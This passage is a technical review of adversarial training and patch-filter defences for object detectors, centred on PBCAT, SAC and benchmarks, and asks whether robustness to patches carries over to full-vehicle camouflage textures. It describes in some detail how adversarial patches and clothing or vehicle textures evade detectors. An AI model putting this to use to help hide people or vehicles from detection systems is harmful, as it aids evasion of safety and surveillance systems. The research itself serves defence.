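PBCAT starts from the box round each object in a training photograph. A coin toss decides whether the object gets a patch at all, so the detector keeps seeing clean objects too. If it does, the program picks the patch's centre at random, usually near the middle of the box, and makes the patch a square with side

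$$s = \lambda\sqrt{w^2+h^2}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{5} \approx 0.28$$

where $w$ and $h$ are the width and height of the box. For a box twice as tall as it is wide, this gives a square with 20% of the box's area.

Next, the program cuts the square into an 8-by-8 grid of tiles. It computes the gradient of the detector's loss and averages its size within each tile, then keeps the 32 tiles with the largest averages and discards the rest. The attack then occupies only about 10% of the box, in the places where the detector is most sensitive. Earlier methods found good places for a patch by trial and error, which takes many runs of the network.

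Finally, PBCAT adds bounded global noise to the whole image. The result is

$$x_{adv} = x + \delta_p \odot M + \delta_g, \qquad \|\delta_p\|_\infty \le \tfrac{64}{255}, \quad \|\delta_g\|_\infty \le \tfrac{4}{255}$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $\delta_p$ the patch pattern, $M$ the mask that keeps the chosen tiles, and $\delta_g$ the noise. The limit on the tiles is worth noticing. They may shift a pixel by only a quarter of the brightness range, so the object's own colours still show through. A printed patch hides those colours completely. PBCAT's training patches are therefore considerably fainter than the patch it faces in the test.

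Constructing a fresh attack before each weight update is slow. For example, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik designed a patch method for image classifiers in 2020 that takes $t$ passes through the network to place a patch and $k$ more to fill it. Extended to a photograph with $n$ objects, it would need $n(t+k)$ passes, or 200 if $n$, $t$ and $k$ are all 10. PBCAT needs one because it uses FreeAT, in which a single backward pass produces the gradients for both the weights and the attack. Each batch of images is used eight times in a row, and each repeat slightly strengthens the existing attack instead of starting a new one. Training Faster R-CNN this way took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for training with noise alone.

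### Patches alone did almost nothing

Li and colleagues then ran an ablation study of the method. The figures below are AP50, and the row for noise alone comes from AdvOD, an earlier detector by some of the same researchers.

| Training | Printed patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Square patches only | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Bounded global noise only | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
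| Square patches and noise | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| Selected tiles and noise (full PBCAT) | 77.6% | 60.2% or 63.3% | 56.4% |

Li and colleagues report 60.2% for the full method against AdvTexture in their main results but 63.3% in the ablation, which adds components one at a time. The conference version has the same discrepancy. Nothing below depends on which figure is correct.

Training on patches alone left the detector almost as poor at detecting people in the adversarial clothing as it was with no defence. This is the most direct evidence available on whether patch training protects against full-surface textures, and it clearly indicates that it does not. AD-YOLO, a related defence that trains a detector on images with patches and teaches it to report the patches as a separate class, did just as badly. When Li and colleagues rebuilt it on Faster R-CNN, it scored 39.0% against the printed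 patch, 0.5% against AdvTexture and 0.2% against AdvCaT.

However, the patch-only detector was also slightly worse than the undefended one against the printed patch, the kind of attack it had trained for, so its results are little evidence of whether a defence that does stop patches would also stop textures. Its poor performance may be partly due to the faint training patches. It also used plain squares, without the selection of sensitive tiles that made a large difference later. Li and colleagues don't report a version with selected tiles but without noise, which would have been a much fairer test of patches alone.

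The results also depend on the backbone each version started from. A backbone is a network that has already learned to extract visual features from a large collection of images, and the detector is built on it. Li and colleagues started from a backbone that had itself been through adversarial training with noise, which they consider necessary for success. Their appendix gives this as the general set-up but does not confirm it for each row of the ablation. If the patch-only detector started from an ordinary backbone, some of its failure would be due to that. Results for MTD, another noise-trained detector, show how large the effect could be. Li and colleagues trained MTD without the hardened backbone, and it scored 1.4% against AdvTexture, compared with AdvOD's 30.5%. Against AdvCaT, the scores were much closer, at 34.5% for MTD and 39.6% for AdvOD. The two detectors also differ in other ways,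 so these gaps can't be attributed to the backbone alone.

Every row probably used the hardened backbone. If so, the result is stronger evidence against patch training, since even starting from a backbone hardened against noise didn't help.

### Noise did more than patches

AdvOD beat the patch-only detector on all three attacks, by 21 points on the printed patch and by 29 and 39 points on the textures, even though its noise-only training included nothing like a patch or a patterned shirt. Li and colleagues point out that AdvOD's developers had not designed or tested it for physical attacks.

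Whether patches add anything on top of noise depends on their form. Solid squares raised the score against the printed patch from 56.1% to 72.8% but lowered it against both textures, by 6 points for AdvTexture and 20 for AdvCaT. The detector seems to have specialised in patches at the expense of textures. The comparison isn't quite clean, because Li and colleagues downloaded the finished AdvOD detector instead of training one alongside their own, but they broadly followed its training recipe, and a 20-point drop is hard to dismiss.

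Selected tiles had the opposite effect. Compared with noise alone, the full method gained about 30 points against AdvTexture and 17 against AdvCaT. So patches can contribute to protection against textures, at least when noise accompanies them and someone has chosen their shape carefully. The full set of variations shows how carefully:

| Patches used with the noise | Printed patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
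|---|---|---|---|
| Solid square | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| 64 tiles, random half kept | 59.0% | 14.2% | 47.0% |
| 64 tiles, most sensitive 30% kept | 51.3% | 43.7% | 52.6% |
| 64 tiles, most sensitive half kept | 77.6% | 60.2% or 63.3% | 56.4% |
| 64 tiles, most sensitive 70% kept | 63.0% | 19.0% | 43.7% |
| Single pixels, most sensitive half kept | 67.4% | 20.4% | 59.4% |
| 16 tiles, most sensitive half kept | 78.3% | 50.8% | 46.2% |
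| 16 tiles, square 1.5 times as wide | 80.4% | 49.1% | 38.5% |
| 16 tiles, square twice as wide | 63.4% | 24.6% | 43.6% |

Five of these nine recipes left the detector weaker against AdvTexture than noise alone did. Keeping 70% of the tiles instead of 50% lowered the score by 41 points. A method this sensitive to its settings needs tuning, and Li and colleagues compared settings on the same three attacks they used for their main results. Some of PBCAT's lead over other defences may therefore come from settings that suit these attacks. Different settings might work better against a new texture, such as one on a car.

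The last three rows test whether training on larger patches, the obvious remedy, closes the gap between patches and textures. In a box twice as tall as it is wide, the largest square has 80% of the box's area and sticks out at the sides, although the program still discards half of its tiles. Doubling the patch's width halved the score against AdvTexture and also weakened the detector against the printed patch. Li and colleagues call this a collapse of training and guess that the network lacks capacity or that such a large patch destroys too much of the object. The score against AdvCaT, however, fell by less than three points. Nothing in the table suggests that training on larger patches would protect detectors against full-surface textures.

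### Other detectors gave uneven results

Faster R-CNN works in two stages, proposing regions that might hold an object and then classifying them. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on FCOS, which detects objects in one stage, and on DN-DETR, which uses a transformer. For both, they halved the limit on patch strength and made the patches smaller.

| Detector and training | Printed patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
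|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, ordinary | 53.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| FCOS, noise only | 29.9% | 30.1% | 17.7% |
| FCOS, PBCAT | 58.0% | 55.1% | 26.0% |
| DN-DETR, ordinary | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| DN-DETR, noise only | 23.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DN-DETR, PBCAT | 56.3% | 16.8% | 56.8% |

PBCAT had the best score in every column, but its protection varied greatly. It protected FCOS fairly well against AdvTexture but poorly against AdvCaT, while DN-DETR showed the opposite pattern. Testing DN-DETR on AdvCaT alone would have made it look about as robust to adversarial clothing as Faster R-CNN.

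Noise-only training was even less dependable. It did not protect DN-DETR against either texture, and it made FCOS much worse against the printed patch. The strong results of noise-only training on Faster R-CNN therefore do not hold for all detectors. Li and colleagues do not report patch-only training for FCOS or DN-DETR, so the finding that patches alone fail against textures comes from a single architecture.

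The tests did not include any YOLO detectors, because nobody had released a hardened backbone for that family and training one was too large a job. This omission matters for vehicle detection because most of the simulator attacks on cars target YOLOv3.

### Patch training can work against patches

Earlier experiments suggest that Li and colleagues' patch-only detector was an unusually weak example. Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021), in *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, fine-tuned YOLOv3 on patched images as a baseline for their own defence. On Inria they placed a patch on each person, with sides 80% as long as the shorter side of the person, and computed it afresh for each image in a fixed number of steps. More steps make a stronger attack. They then tested the detector with attacks of various strengths. The figures are mean average precision (mAP), which is AP averaged over object classes, though here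 "person" is the only class:

| Steps in the test attack | Ordinary YOLOv3 | Trained on 30-step attacks | Trained on 80-step attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 87.4% | 88.9% | 84.0% |
| 10 | 6.0% | 90.1% | not given |
| 50 | 0.0% | 67.8% | 97.6% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 48.6% | 97.6% |
| 200 | not given | not given | 67.2% |
| 300 | not given | not given | 68.3% |

Both hardened detectors did far better than the ordinary one, which a 50-step attack defeated completely. But the detector trained on 30-step attacks lost more than 40 points as the attack increased from 10 steps to 100. Training on stronger attacks raised the number of steps needed to exploit this weakness but did not remove it. The test patches had the same size, shape and position as the training patches, so the falling scores show that the detectors did not generalise even to stronger versions of the same attack.

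In the table, the detector trained on 80-step attacks scored suspiciously higher on people under attack (97.6%) than on people without patches (84.0%). Chiang and colleagues had noticed the same effect with patches of random noise, which raised the score of their first hardened detector from 88.9% to 95.4%. They suspect that the detector had learned to treat the patch as a sign of a person, because every person in the attacked training images wore one. PBCAT's random placement and coin toss make that shortcut less useful. If a detector does rely on it, its score against patches exaggerates how well it recognises the person, and a texture with no separate patch removes that clue.

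Chiang and colleagues tested only patches. A texture test on their better detector would have been more informative than PBCAT's patch-only row, because that detector did resist patches. Their results also come from a baseline they wanted to beat, and a team committed to patch training might have got better results.

### Surviving old attacks is much easier

*Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* is an early attempt to build patch training into a detector. Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse alternated between training a second network to produce patches and training the detector to resist them. Their patches cover 5% to 25% of the image and make the detector report objects that aren't there, which is a different problem from hiding a car. The comparison between old and new attacks is still useful because it shows how misleading a transfer test can be.

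An ordinary Faster R-CNN scored an mAP of 41.8% on clean images and 3.9% with an adversarial patch. The hardened version scored 33.1% against patches made for the ordinary detector, close to its 36.4% with a patch of random noise. But when Gittings and colleagues made new patches against the hardened detector, it scored 5.6%. A larger network, Mask R-CNN with a ResNeXt-101 backbone, scored 14.9% in the same test, so the training gave it some protection.

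Gittings and colleagues also tested patches in a different style, made with a method that favours more natural images. Even when these patches were made to attack the ordinary Faster R-CNN, the patch-trained version scored only 9.7%. They think this is because their patch-making network never produced anything similar enough during training. If a change of style can defeat a patch-trained detector, a change from a square patch to a whole painted surface is unlikely to be easier for it to handle.

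*KDAT* (Yerushalmi Levi, Grolman and colleagues, AAAI 2025), a more recent defence, has the same weakness in a milder form. It fine-tunes a detector using a frozen copy of that detector. The copy receives a clean photograph, and the detector receives the same photograph with a patch. Training pushes the detector to match the copy's outputs and internal features. Where the patch hides part of the scene, the copy's internal features come from an image with a black patch in the same place, so the detector learns to ignore the area instead of inferring what is behind it. In the main experiments, 200 training images were enough.

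KDAT generalised well to patches it had not trained on. On Inria, one natural-looking patch left the ordinary Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 39.7% and the fine-tuned one with 91.4%. Another, which Thys and colleagues had designed to lower objectness, left them with 42.7% and 66.5%. But these patches existed before the fine-tuning. When Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues attacked the fine-tuned detectors directly, the average number of optimisation steps needed for a successful patch rose only from 325 to 351 for Faster R-CNN and from 384 to 426 for the transformer-based DETR, which would barely slow an attacker with full access. The main experiments include no full-surface textures.

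PBCAT holds up better under direct attack, scoring 77.6% against the printed patch, but transfer attacks overstate its robustness too. The hardened Faster R-CNN scored 90.9% against T-SEA, a patch made for the ordinary version. Li and colleagues also ran PBCAT on four videos of people in real AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothing, and it found the wearers in most frames. The videos came from the teams that made the attacks, and the garments could not have been tailored to the new detector, so this was an easier test than the rendered clothing.

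### Mixed training attacks

Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, compared training attacks more systematically than earlier work. They excluded physical attacks, which are hard to reproduce consistently, and patches, which have to be measured by properties such as size and shape rather than by how faintly they disturb the image. Their findings cover only digital disturbances of the whole image, but they bear on the choice of training attacks in general.

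In one benchmark, a YOLOv3 detector pretrained on COCO was fine-tuned on VOC2007 images altered by one or more attacks. Robustness to one attack often failed to carry over to another, and it carried over better in one direction than in the other. OSFD, which distorts the internal features that detectors rely on, was the most damaging attack tested. It lowered mAP from 75.8% to 6.6% for the detector without adversarial training. Training on the strongest version of EBAD, which makes detectors mislabel objects, raised mAP under OSFD to 49.4%. Training on OSFD raised it to 69.1% and also gave 53.5% against the strongest EBAD.

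The detector did better still when three quarters of its training images came from OSFD and one quarter from EBAD. It scored 68.9% against OSFD and 64.8% against EBAD, a gain of 11 points against EBAD with almost no loss against OSFD. Winter and colleagues attribute the gain to the attacks' different aims, since one disturbs both the position and the class of objects and the other mostly disturbs the class. They appear to have reused attacks made for the ordinary detectors, so their figures probably overstate how well the detector would do against an attacker who adapts.

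PBCAT's success with patches and noise together and the failure of patches alone both fit this pattern. The benchmark makes it more plausible that the failure reflects a general tendency of adversarial training rather than something peculiar to one experiment. It can't show that textures are a stronger attack than patches, since it includes neither.

### From clothes to cars

Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no experiment in which researchers trained a detector on patches and then optimised a full-vehicle texture against it, though three tests come close.

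Li and colleagues attacked PBCAT on all 80 COCO categories, which include cars, buses and trucks, with patches covering 1% to 5% of each box. AP50 averaged over the categories was 18.4% with ordinary training, 30.7% with training on noise alone and 37.8% with PBCAT. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* uses a patch on the vehicle's side that covers 25% of its box and is optimised over many views. The rest of the vehicle keeps its paint, and the defence relies on a system that interacts with its surroundings rather than on hardening a fixed detector. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) camouflages vehicles to attack systems that combine several cameras into one view from above, then fine-tunes those systems on 500 examples of its own camouflage. The training and test attacks are therefore the same kind.

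The remaining evidence comes from tests on clothed people, and there are reasons to expect it to carry over to vehicles. Adversarial textures for clothing and for vehicles both cover most of the object, work from many sides and come from an optimiser with full access to the detector. PBCAT was also trained on the whole of COCO, so its training was not specific to people. There is also no reason a patch would cover more of a car than of a person.

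The size of the effect is much harder to carry over from clothing to vehicles. AdvTexture and AdvCaT leave an ordinary Faster R-CNN detecting almost nothing, so a modest benefit from patch training might not show up against them. Several of the vehicle textures are weaker. RAUCA's original version, for example, left YOLOv3 with an AP50 of 30.4%, and a patch-trained detector might score somewhat higher. Cars are also rigid and shiny, and their camouflage leaves the glass and tyres uncovered, while clothes wrinkle and leave the head uncovered. No one has measured how these differences affect a hardened detector.

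On present evidence, patch training alone probably gives little protection against a well-made full-body camouflage, and composite training probably gives some. The judgement about patch training alone depends mainly on a single table row, for a detector that wasn't robust to patches either.

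## Patch filters and benchmarks tested on larger textures

A patch filter cleans the image before it reaches the detector, whereas patch-based training changes the detector itself. The filter is trained on examples of adversarial patches to mark the pixels that seem to belong to one, and it then paints over them. It works with any detector, without retraining. But filters are trained on the same small, flat patterns as patch-trained detectors, so they may miss a texture that covers a vehicle. If they do detect it, they may paint over most of the vehicle.

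### How Segment and Complete removes a patch

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-stage filter called SAC. In the first stage, a segmentation network estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch, and the pixels above 0.5 form a rough mask. Liu and colleagues trained this network on 55,000 images with patches of 100 by 100 pixels, then trained it adversarially on new patches optimised to evade it.

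The rough mask usually has gaps, so the second stage completes it on the assumption that the patch is a square of roughly known size. The completed mask is

$$\hat M_{SC} = \bigcup \Big\{ M^{s,(i,j)} \;:\; \frac{d_H\big(\hat M_{PS},\, M^{s,(i,j)}\big)}{s^2} \le \gamma \Big\}$$

where $\hat M_{PS}$ is the rough mask, $M^{s,(i,j)}$ is a square with sides of $s$ pixels and its top left corner at $(i,j)$, and $d_H$ counts the pixels on which two masks disagree. SAC blacks out every square that agrees with the rough mask to within the tolerance $\gamma$. Suppose the network misses 1,500 of the 10,000 pixels in a patch and wrongly marks 500 outside it. The disagreement is then 20%, and any tolerance of at least 0.2 guarantees that the completed mask covers the whole patch.

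Liu and colleagues tested SAC on COCO and on xView, a collection of overhead images, against attacks with full knowledge of the defence. The figures are mAP for Faster R-CNN:

| Defence | COCO, no patch | COCO, patch | xView, no patch | xView, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 14.4% | 27.2% | 5.3% |
| Adversarial training | 40.2% | 18.6% | 22.2% | 7.2% |
| SAC | 49.0% | 44.0% | 27.2% | 22.1% |

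Most of the gain on COCO came from adversarially training the segmentation network. With neither that training nor shape completion, the filter scored only 18.7%.

### Why the region has to be small

In these tests the patch was placed at random in the image, so blacking it out usually left most objects visible. Liu and colleagues argue that removing the patch loses no information if the attacker has already overwritten everything in that region. They add that a fainter patch may leave useful information underneath, which the filter destroys.

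Full-body camouflage makes this loss much worse. The texture replaces the paint colour, but the photograph still contains the shading that shows the shape of the bonnet and doors. A filter that removed the whole texture would remove that shading too, leaving a black silhouette with windows, tyres and lights, from which a detector might still recognise some vehicles. Liu and colleagues suggest fine-tuning detectors on images with randomly placed black blocks. This might help, but a block beside a car is much easier to ignore than one that replaces its body.

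The completion stage also fails on large textures. On COCO, SAC considers squares of up to 125 pixels a side, or 15,625 pixels. If a camouflaged car fills a region of 300 by 150 pixels and the network marks all of it, the mask contains 45,000 pixels and differs from even the best-placed square on 29,375 of them, 1.88 times the square's area. A tolerance that loose would be unusable, because even at a tolerance of 1, SAC would black out an image in which the network had marked nothing. For patches of unknown shape, SAC adds the rough mask to the completed one. This worked well on circles, triangles and other shapes with the same number of pixels as the training patches, but it gives up the guarantee.

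All this assumes that the segmentation network recognises the camouflage at all. If it doesn't, the detector receives the adversarial texture unchanged.

### A benchmark of eleven defences

Zheng, Sun and colleagues ran the largest comparison of patch defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (ICCV 2025). They made 94 patches with 13 attack methods against 11 detectors and applied each patch to 1,000 photographs, for a total of 94,000 images. All the tests involve detecting people. Most of the patches hide a person, and a few make the detector report one who isn't there.

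The collection includes patterns designed for clothing, such as AdvTexture. In the PBCAT experiments AdvTexture covered most of a person's clothes, but this benchmark uses it as a flat patch. According to the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, each hiding pattern was simply attached to every labelled person. The benchmark reproduces AdvCloak, another clothing pattern, only for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3. The table gives AP50 for six of the defences.

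| Defence | All hiding patches, mean | AdvTexture as a patch | AdvCloak as a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 44.4% | not given |
| SAC | 60.9% | 58.8% | 4.2% |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.1% | 64.3% | 18.3% |
| DIFFender | 56.2% | 60.0% | 27.4% |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 68.2% | 52.2% |
| PAD | 76.1% | 72.8% | 59.0% |
| NutNet | 76.5% | 80.2% | 64.1% |

Without patches the detectors average 92.7%, so even the best filters recover only part of the loss. NutNet reconstructs images with a network trained to reproduce only clean ones, and masks the parts it reconstructs poorly. PAD uses a large general-purpose segmentation model to look for regions that differ from their surroundings. It takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for video.

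On this benchmark, Ad-YOLO scores 64.3% against AdvTexture, compared with 0.5% against the AdvTexture clothing that the PBCAT team tailored to it. The benchmark's pattern covers less of the person and targets an undefended detector. Because the detectors also differ, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from coverage. It does show that a good score on pasted patches is weak evidence of robustness to a tailored texture.

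The AdvCloak results suggest that some filters learn to recognize particular patterns rather than patches in general. SAC almost completely fails on AdvCloak, even though it is an ordinary rectangle. When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their own, more varied patches, which did not include AdvCloak, its score on AdvCloak rose to 71.3%. The same retraining raised Ad-YOLO's score only to 22.4%. More varied examples might therefore also help some filters with vehicle textures, provided that removing the texture leaves enough of the vehicle to detect.

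In a result directly relevant to camouflage, the filters located larger patches more accurately, but the detectors then did worse at finding the people. This could be because removing a larger patch also removes more of the person, though larger patches are stronger attacks in any case. NAPGuard located patches best, but the attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. In tests with printed patches, PAD often mistook people for patches, an error that would be especially serious with a vehicle covered in an unusual texture.

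### Adaptive attacks and the limits of a stored dataset

The main benchmark scores come from patches made before the filter was added. Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, which substantially bypassed existing defences. SAC was among the easiest to bypass, although the attack used against it reproduced the one in SAC's own paper, by Liu and colleagues. In that paper, SAC lost only one point on COCO at the same patch size. One difference is that Zheng and colleagues put the patch on the person, while Liu and colleagues placed it at random.

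PAD held up best. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to its complex segmentation model, which makes it difficult to obtain useful gradients for an attack, so they instead tried to make the patch resemble its surroundings. PAD's result is weak evidence that it is secure, because an attacker may find a better substitute for those gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes this problem.

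Two of the eleven defences are certified, meaning they come with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee holds only within limits on the number and size of the patches, and full-body camouflage exceeds any limit meant for small patches.

Stored images are useful for ranking filters on identical attacks, and this collection exposed failures that smaller tests had missed. Stored images can't measure the worst case, because an adaptive attacker needs new images for every defence. This collection also can't measure protection for vehicles, because it contains only people with patches pasted onto them. Zheng and colleagues leave attacks printed on surfaces such as clothes or cars to future work.

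### Smoothing a repainted vehicle

Defences are rarely tested against camouflage that covers a whole vehicle. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (March 2026) includes a small test of this kind in its supplement. Its attack fine-tunes an image generator to restyle the vehicle in a photograph while lowering the detector's confidence. The "image-level" version makes the vehicle resemble its immediate surroundings, while the "scene-level" version makes it resemble something typical of the scene, for example by giving an aeroplane the colours of the sky.

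The supplement tries two standard filters on the COCO test images, 400 photographs of vehicles that include aeroplanes and boats as well as road vehicles. Non-local means denoising averages each pixel with others whose surroundings look similar. Bilateral filtering averages nearby pixels of similar colour, which smooths surfaces but keeps edges. The resulting AP50 scores are:

| Images | Faster R-CNN, image-level | Faster R-CNN, scene-level | ViTDet, image-level | ViTDet, scene-level |
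|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vehicles | 85.6% | 85.6% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Camouflaged, no filter | 15.0% | 16.6% | 19.2% | 12.5% |
| Camouflaged, denoised | 29.8% | 28.2% | 36.4% | 27.4% |
| Camouflaged, bilateral filter | 21.4% | 25.4% | 25.5% | 23.0% |

Denoising recovers only 11 to 18 points, even though the attack was not designed to withstand it. Faster R-CNN scores 65% to 67% on vehicles restyled without attacking the detector and far lower on the filtered images, so most of the adversarial effect survives. According to the study, this is because the attack changes the vehicle's general appearance instead of relying on fine detail that smoothing would remove. However, neither filter was trained on patches, so the test provides no direct evidence about SAC or its successors.

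The study also compares its camouflage with two flat patches on the same vehicles. On COCO, Faster R-CNN scored 75.4% and 73.8% with the patches and an average of 15.8% with the camouflage. The camouflage's greater coverage probably explains some of the difference, but each patch also had to look natural and work on every image, while the generator made a new pattern for each photograph.

That freedom is the main reason for caution about vehicles on a real road. The attack has no three-dimensional model of the vehicle, so it works from a single viewpoint. A photograph of the same car from behind would get a different pattern, and the two might not fit together in one paint job. The attack uses the brightness of the original photograph as a rough substitute for shading. In a small physical test, the researchers projected 15 of the patterns onto 3D-printed models, and all 15 scored below the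 detection threshold. But the camera stood close to the projector, and the thresholds were high, at 0.948 for aerial images and 0.806 for COCO. One group of vehicles had scores of up to about 0.7, so some of them might have counted as detected at a more ordinary threshold.

### Textures on objects that a robot handles

*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did use three-dimensional models, but to attack vision-language-action models, which control a robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction. The adversarial texture covers an object that the robot has to handle, and the attack succeeds if the robot fails its task.

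They compared the texture with a flat patch from different viewpoints. In simulation, the rate at which the patch caused failures fell from 100% to 67.4% when the camera angle changed and to 63.4% when the object rotated. The texture's rate stayed between 80.8% and 88.1%. With a real robot and shifted object positions, the texture caused failure in about 67% of trials, compared with 50% to 57% for a patch optimised over varied conditions.

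Chen and colleagues also tested the texture against JPEG compression, added noise, median blur and a reduced number of colours. The robot's task failure rate stayed between 86.6% and 87.3%, almost the same as without a defence. They report no such test for the flat patch, so it's unclear whether textures survive these defences better than patches do. The result is consistent with the vehicle study's finding that simple image processing is a poor defence against a texture spread over an object. However, a robot's task can fail for many reasons, and these failure rates aren't comparable with a detector's AP50 or miss rate.

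### A detector that changes from frame to frame

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, argue that adversarial training overfits to the attacks used in it. They train their defence only on clean images. For each frame, a second network turns random numbers into small adjustments to the detector's weights, producing ten variants of the detector. Each variant receives the image with its pixels shuffled inside small blocks, in an order that the variant has learned to process. A patch that fools one variant is less likely to fool them all, and the attacker can't know which variants will be in use.

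The tests cover patches on stop signs, people, traffic lights and cars. They include a detector trained on patched stop signs, which makes them useful for judging patch training as well. The figures are attack success rates, so lower is better for the defender:

| Target and patch | No defence | Trained on patched stop signs | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, SysAdv patch | 72.8% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
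| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
| Person, square patch | 58.7% | 64.6% | 8.8% |
| Car, patch in a fixed position | 91.3% | 61.4% | 24.7% |
| Car, patch position free | 86.8% | 50.4% | 28.8% |

Training on stop signs gave some protection to cars but none to people, so the benefit can transfer to a new kind of object but doesn't always. The patches were made for the undefended detector, and patches made for the trained detector would probably have been more effective.

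Wu and colleagues attacked AdROD adaptively, using stop signs, and the success rate rose only from 19.5% to 25.7%. The attack may have been too weak. When they optimised the patch against ten variants instead of two, it became less effective even against the ordinary detector, which suggests that the optimisation was working poorly. AdROD also has a mode that saves computation by running the variants only after a tracked object suddenly disappears. A vehicle whose camouflage worked from the moment it came into view would never trigger this check.

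None of the attacks covered a whole vehicle. The closest was a semi-transparent pattern over an entire stop sign. Up to an opacity of 30%, AdROD resisted it better than the detector trained on patched stop signs, although the two had done about equally well against solid patches. At higher opacities, every detector performed worse. The patch-trained detector therefore lost some of its advantage when the attack covered the whole object, even though it had trained on stop signs. However, a stop sign is flat and its colours and lettering remain visible through a faint overlay, whereas vehicle camouflage replaces the paint and has to work all around a three-dimensional body.

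## Why robustness to patches need not extend to a whole vehicle

Photographs of patched vehicles and photographs of camouflaged vehicles are mostly different images, so a low loss on patches does not guarantee a low loss on camouflage. It is harder to say how badly a patch-trained detector is likely to fail, partly because a camouflage attacker works under a restriction that does not apply to the patches used in training.

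### Two sets of images

Take a photograph $x$ of a car, shot from camera position $c$ in weather $w$. Its patched versions and its camouflaged versions form two sets:

$$\mathcal{P}(x)=\{\,x+\delta\odot M \;:\; M\in\mathcal{M},\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\beta\,\}$$

$$\mathcal{C}(x)=\{\,M_c\odot R(G,T;c,w)+(1-M_c)\odot B_{c,w} \;:\; T\in\mathcal{T}\,\}$$

In the patch set, $\mathcal{M}$ holds the small masks that training permits and $\beta$ limits how far each pixel may move. The camouflage set lays the rendered car over a street scene, in the notation of the simulator attacks, and $\mathcal{T}$ contains every texture that a printer can produce. For either set, written $\mathcal{A}$, the worst-case loss of a detector $f$ is

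$$L_{\mathcal{A}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in\mathcal{A}(x)}\ell\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, call an attacker "foreseen" if the perturbations available to the attacker all lie within the set used in training. The maximum loss over a set can't exceed the maximum over a larger set that contains it, so a low worst-case training loss also limits the loss a foreseen attacker can cause. If every camouflaged image were also a permitted patched image, good scores against patches would be enough to show robustness to camouflage.

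A detector can find every car under every permitted patch and still miss camouflaged cars. Suppose a second detector gives the same outputs as the first, except that it reports nothing on camouflaged images that no permitted patch can produce. It misses every car in those images, but its patch losses are identical to the first detector's, so no test using permitted patches can distinguish the two.

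The opposite inference is safer. A painter may leave the car its original colour and paint a single square on the door, so the camouflage set includes, roughly, the patches that fit on the bodywork. Robustness to all camouflage would therefore bring robustness to those patches. (Training patches also land on windows and road, so strictly neither set contains the other.)

Real networks are less perverse than the altered detector, and tend to treat similar images alike. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, turn this into a bound that doesn't require one set to contain the other. They prove it for classifiers. If $h(x)$ is the list of raw class scores for image $x$, and camouflage is the more damaging attack, then with high probability

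$$L_{\mathcal{C}}(h)-L_{\mathcal{P}}(h)\le \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x'\in\mathcal{C}(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x_i)\|_2+\max_{x'\in\mathcal{P}(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x_i)\|_2\Big)+D$$

Here $M_1$ limits how fast the loss can change with the scores, and $D$ accounts for the error from measuring only $n$ images. With 1,000 images and 95% confidence, $D$ is about 4% of the largest possible loss. Patch training can shrink the second maximum, which measures how far patches move the scores. But the first maximum measures how far camouflage moves them, and evaluating it requires attacking the network with camouflage. Without that test, the bound explains how protection could carry over but doesn't show that it does.

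Clothing experiments show how much the choice of set matters. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took the rendering method behind AdvCaT, removed the part that makes the pattern look like ordinary camouflage, and let the optimiser choose every pixel of the clothing's texture. The new set contains the old patterns and many more. A Faster R-CNN trained on bounded global noise scored an AP50 of 6.0% against a texture optimised for it, and FCOS scored 5.2% against the free texture. Noise training had given 30% to 40% against the more restricted textures used by Li and colleagues, whose team overlaps with this one. The set argument predicts this drop, though image sizes and other settings may differ between the two papers.

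This considerably weakens the case for noise training and raises a doubt about PBCAT, whose clothing tests used only the restricted textures. Most simulator attacks on cars optimise the texture freely, as Zhang and colleagues did.

### How much of the vehicle a training patch covers

PBCAT gives each patch a side of $\sqrt{2}/5$ times the diagonal of the object's box. A box of 100 by 100 pixels has a diagonal of 141 pixels, so the patch measures 40 by 40 pixels and covers 16% of the box. PBCAT keeps half of the patch's tiles, leaving 800 altered pixels, or 8% of the box.

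If painted bodywork fills half of the same box, which is a rough guess for a car, a full-body texture controls 5,000 pixels, about six times as many. It can also change each pixel more. PBCAT's limit of 64/255 allows a mid-grey pixel's brightness to change by a quarter of the full range, while paint can make the pixel nearly black or white.

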